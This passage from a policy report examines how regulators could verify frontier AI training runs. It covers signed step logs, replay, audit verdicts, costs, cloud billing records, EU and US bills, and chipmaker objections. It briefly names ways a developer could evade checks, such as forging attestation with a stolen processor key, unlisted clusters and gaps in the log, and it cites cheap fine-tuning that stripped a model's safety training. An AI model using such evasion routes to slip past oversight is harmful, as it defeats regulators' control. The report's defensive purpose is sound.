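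When an entry arrives, the server selects that step for replay with probability 0.001. If it does, the developer has to keep the weights and optimizer state from just before the step. Together these take about 14 bytes per weight in a common training method, so one copy takes up 2.8 terabytes and 720 copies take up about 2 petabytes.

The cluster would have to hold the state of the last few steps until the server replied. If each accelerator saved only its own part, it would copy about 340 megabytes per step. That takes 0.03 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, roughly the transfer rate between host and GPU in confidential mode.

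The unannounced requests need a short time limit, say two minutes, but the log can have a longer one. If the reviewer's server breaks down, the developer could store log entries for up to an hour and send them later, which is better than stopping 8,192 accelerators.

### Pass, unresolved or fail

Baker and colleagues separate checking declared computation from ruling out undeclared computation, and a reviewer should give a verdict on each. In the example, the first verdict would cover whether model e05d came from the approved plan, and the second would cover whether any of the developer's 20,000 chips did undeclared work.

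The check passes if the agreed evidence exists for every line of the plan and something besides the developer's word explains each discrepancy. It fails if reliable evidence contradicts the plan or the developer refuses to supply evidence, and is otherwise unresolved.

An unresolved result must have consequences for the developer, or a cheating developer would always prefer a missing record to a false one. The plan could bar the developer from releasing the model until the reviewer has settled the matter. It could also set a date after which an unresolved result becomes a fail, with an exception for causes outside the developer's control.

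| Event | Pass | Unresolved | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced server | The new server passed attestation before it received weights, and repair records account for the old one | The attestation came late, or nobody can find the old server | The new server never passed, or the old one was training an undeclared model |
| Return to saved weights | The weights match an earlier entry, and the log covers the abandoned steps | The developer has lost the data or weights for the abandoned steps | The abandoned steps used undeclared data |
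| Return to older firmware | The plan allowed that version | The version kept no log, but repair records and power readings suggest maintenance | The chips trained a model under a version that kept no log |
| Amended plan | The reviewer accepted the new program's hash before the program started | The developer installed an urgent fix first and reported it within a day | The developer changed the program and did not report it |
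| Gap in the log | The developer supplies the missing entries, and a replay confirms them | The weights did not change, but nobody knows what the chips were doing | The weights changed, and no record or replay accounts for the change |
| Refused query | A late answer has a confirmed cause, and a second request succeeds | The chip did not answer, and the cause is unknown | The developer refuses a second request made in writing |

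The reviewer should compare the weight hashes before and after every gap in the log, however short. An hour's gap across the whole cluster could hide 1.2 × 10²² operations, or 600 training steps. That is far too little to train a second model of the same size, but more than enough to alter the first one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. An allowance measured in chip-hours makes sense only for judging whether the chips trained something else during the gap.

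For refused queries, Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a refusal hides a violation. They add that the rules could make refusal itself a violation. A domestic regulator would probably find the second approach easier to enforce, because it would only have to prove the request and the refusal, whereas a criminal court might not accept a presumption of guilt.

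Suppose the log stream from the example run stops for 40 minutes on day 33 because of a network fault. The developer later sends the 400 missing entries, which fit the chain. The reviewer replays the 500-step segment that contains most of them on a trusted cluster of 64 accelerators. The replay takes about four and a half days, and the results match. The model passes, because the replacement of server 417 and the amended program have already been explained.

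The same fault also cut off power readings from the developer's other 11,808 chips for six hours, long enough for them to have done about 10²³ operations. The reviewer therefore leaves the question of undeclared work unresolved and asks for records of the customer requests the chips were supposedly answering.

### Three levels of check

A regulator could rely on the developer's records, require attested records, or combine attested records with inspection. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing for the example run costs about $20 million, a rough scale for judging the extra expense.

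Confidential mode slowed training by 10 to 13% in the most relevant tests, and signed step logs slowed it by up to 19%. Together they could add 17 days and $7 million to the run. The lower figure in the table assumes that logging takes almost no extra time. Both figures are uncertain because the tests used at most eight GPUs.

Inspection costs less than this. If sealing a server takes two person-hours, sealing all 1,024 takes about one person-year. Destroying ten GPUs in a laboratory costs $300,000 in hardware. With cameras, laboratory time and return visits, $1 million to $2 million seems a reasonable guess for the total.

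| | Developer's records only | Attested records | Attested records with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | Staff time | $2–7 million | $3–9 million |
| Reported total conflicts with the developer's own accounts | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| False dataset name in the log | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Steps deleted from the middle of the log | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Certificate signed with a stolen processor key | Does not apply | Missed | Probably caught |
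| Second model trained on the other 11,808 chips | Missed | Caught only if those chips keep attested records too | Probably caught |
| Cluster that appears on no list | Missed | Missed | Caught only with a tip or a purchase record |
| Forbidden material in the approved data | Caught only if someone searches the data | Same | Same |

The entries for attested records assume that the engineering work is finished. Until it is, a reviewer can get attested evidence of chips and firmware, but this evidence can expose few of these lies.

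If the developer owns its servers, paying millions more for attestation without inspection is poor value, because the developer could extract a processor's key and forge the certificates. A regulator can add whistleblower programs cheaply at any level, and Baker and colleagues consider them simple enough to start now.

### Chips the developer owns and chips it rents

When a developer rents its cluster, the cloud company controls the building, the host machines and the switches, so the developer would need the company's help to attach a device to a memory bus. The reviewer can then rely more on attestation and less on seals.

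The reviewer can also use the cloud company's own records. Ansari rates this as deployable today because cloud companies already track chip type, chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. For the example run, the reviewer could ask the company for its billing record of the 9.8 million chip-hours and the list of servers it assigned. Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

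Billing records show only how long a developer used the chips, not what it trained on them. Cloud companies are also not always neutral. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested heavily in Anthropic, which rents computing from them.

If the developer owns the chips, no outside company has comparable records, so the reviewer has to reconstruct them from purchase invoices, power meters and inspections. Over 50 days, the example developer's 20,000 chips provide 24 million chip-hours. The approved run accounts for 9.8 million, and the developer has to explain the other 14.2 million.

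The reviewer may lack the authority to question a cloud company. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would also have covered computing providers and auditors, but it never became law. Until a law covers providers, the approved plan could require the developer to authorize its cloud company to send records directly to the reviewer.

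### What the law provides

As of December 2026, no law in force in the EU or the United States appears to require hardware-signed training records, but the EU's AI Act gives a regulator some of the powers a conformity check needs. Because the example model is above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the Commission presumes that it poses systemic risk, although Gomes notes that the developer can contest this. The developer must also document the computation and training time.

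Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models with access to their source code, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for false or incomplete answers. But the developer can still calculate its total compute in a spreadsheet, with an error of up to 30%. The Commission could probably ask for a signed log that already exists, but it is less clear whether it could order a developer to start keeping one.

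Congress has passed no law on frontier training. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would check the developer | How far it goes | Bearing on training records |
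|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Its compute threshold would require developers to count operations |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Approval before release of an advanced model | The regulator might ask for evidence of how the developer trained the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Binding safety standards and liability for some harms | The regulator could limit "inputs to the development of frontier models" |

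None of the three appears to require hardware-signed records. The SAFE AI Act would create the strongest need for them, since a limit on computing power is hard to enforce without a trustworthy measurement. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors also promise incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. In November, they were still asking experts to comment on the text. Most of the Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

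The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, would have applied only above 10²⁶ operations, seven times the size of the example run. It counted later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so a developer near the limit would have had to keep counting after the main run ended. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but Rep. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the original, has not formally joined the new version.

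The penalties matter as much as the evidence. The July version sets a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A single violation lasting all 50 days of the example run could cost $50 million. If the forbidden run would earn the developer $1 billion, a $50 million fine would deter it only when the chance of discovery is above 95%. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover, and a 40% chance of discovery would be enough to deter the same run.

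Developers may have outside reviewers before any new law passes. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could ask for attestation reports, though nothing suggests the White House requires this.

The Chip Security Act is about smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of becoming law, it would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that helps show whether someone has diverted them. This could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. The mechanism would not have to record what a chip computed, and chips that stay in the United States would not need one. Rehman, who has no legal background,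 objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. Predictable inspection dates would create the same problem for a domestic conformity check.

The bill was not law on December 4. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill. The Chip Security Act may be one of them, since it was under consideration for the defense bill in November.

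### Objections from developers and chipmakers

Firmware that can read a developer's weights to hash them could also help someone steal them. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 blog post that the company's GPUs have no back doors or kill switches and should never have them, because attackers would eventually find them. He accepted optional monitoring software that customers control.

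Outside laboratories could read a logging program's source code, and the program could be limited to sending out signed hashes, with no ability to shut anything down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and covering only operations that use thousands of chips for months. These measures would reduce the risk of abuse, but a flaw in the firmware could still expose every developer that had to install it. There is therefore a strong case for starting with attestation and software logs, which need no new access to the chip's memory.

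The industry's public position on monitoring is also less fixed than it may seem. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account. None of this concerns training logs, but NVIDIA's plan to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies shows that it will accept some compulsory monitoring.

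A check built around one company's keys and reference values would also make that company hard to replace. Developers might avoid AMD's accelerators, for example, if only NVIDIA's could produce the required reports. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying what a report must prove and letting developers choose the chip. The regulator would still depend on chipmakers' sales records to find unlisted chips. Hashim and colleagues report that at a Senate hearing in December 2026, Elizabeth Warren challenged the claim by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to a customer at the center of a smuggling scandal. Huang said he had not known that chips were being diverted to China. A reviewer should compare such records with invoices, customs data and inspections.

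Hashes and a trusted replay cluster can keep most trade secrets away from the reviewer. The log still reveals details such as how long each step took and how often training failed, and someone has to read the code. Financial auditors handle secrets under legal duties of confidentiality, and similar duties could apply here. They would not prevent an employee from remembering a useful technique after changing jobs.

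The added expense and delay are easier to justify for large runs than for small ones. A company with billions in revenue might accept an extra $9 million, but the 17-day delay could matter more if a competitor is about to release a similar model. A regulator could limit this competitive disadvantage by applying the same rules to all large developers. It could also exempt small runs, but it would then miss fine-tuning that needs little computation.

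Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, estimate that replacement chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread. If development began in January 2027, the new chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Hashim and colleagues consider even the SAFE AI Act's 18 months a very long wait, given the pace of AI.

A domestic regulator can start before chips change everywhere, because it needs the changed chips only in clusters large enough to require an approved plan. Baker and colleagues expect that some network taps and sensors could be fitted to existing machines, although both need more research. According to Ansari, governments can still influence the designs of advanced chips because so few companies make them, but this may change within the same years, which gives chipmakers a reason to start soon. In the meantime, Baker and colleagues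 recommend pilot programs, which could begin with voluntary commitments from AI companies. A pilot on a cluster like the example's would test step logging on thousands of accelerators, whereas the largest published test used two.
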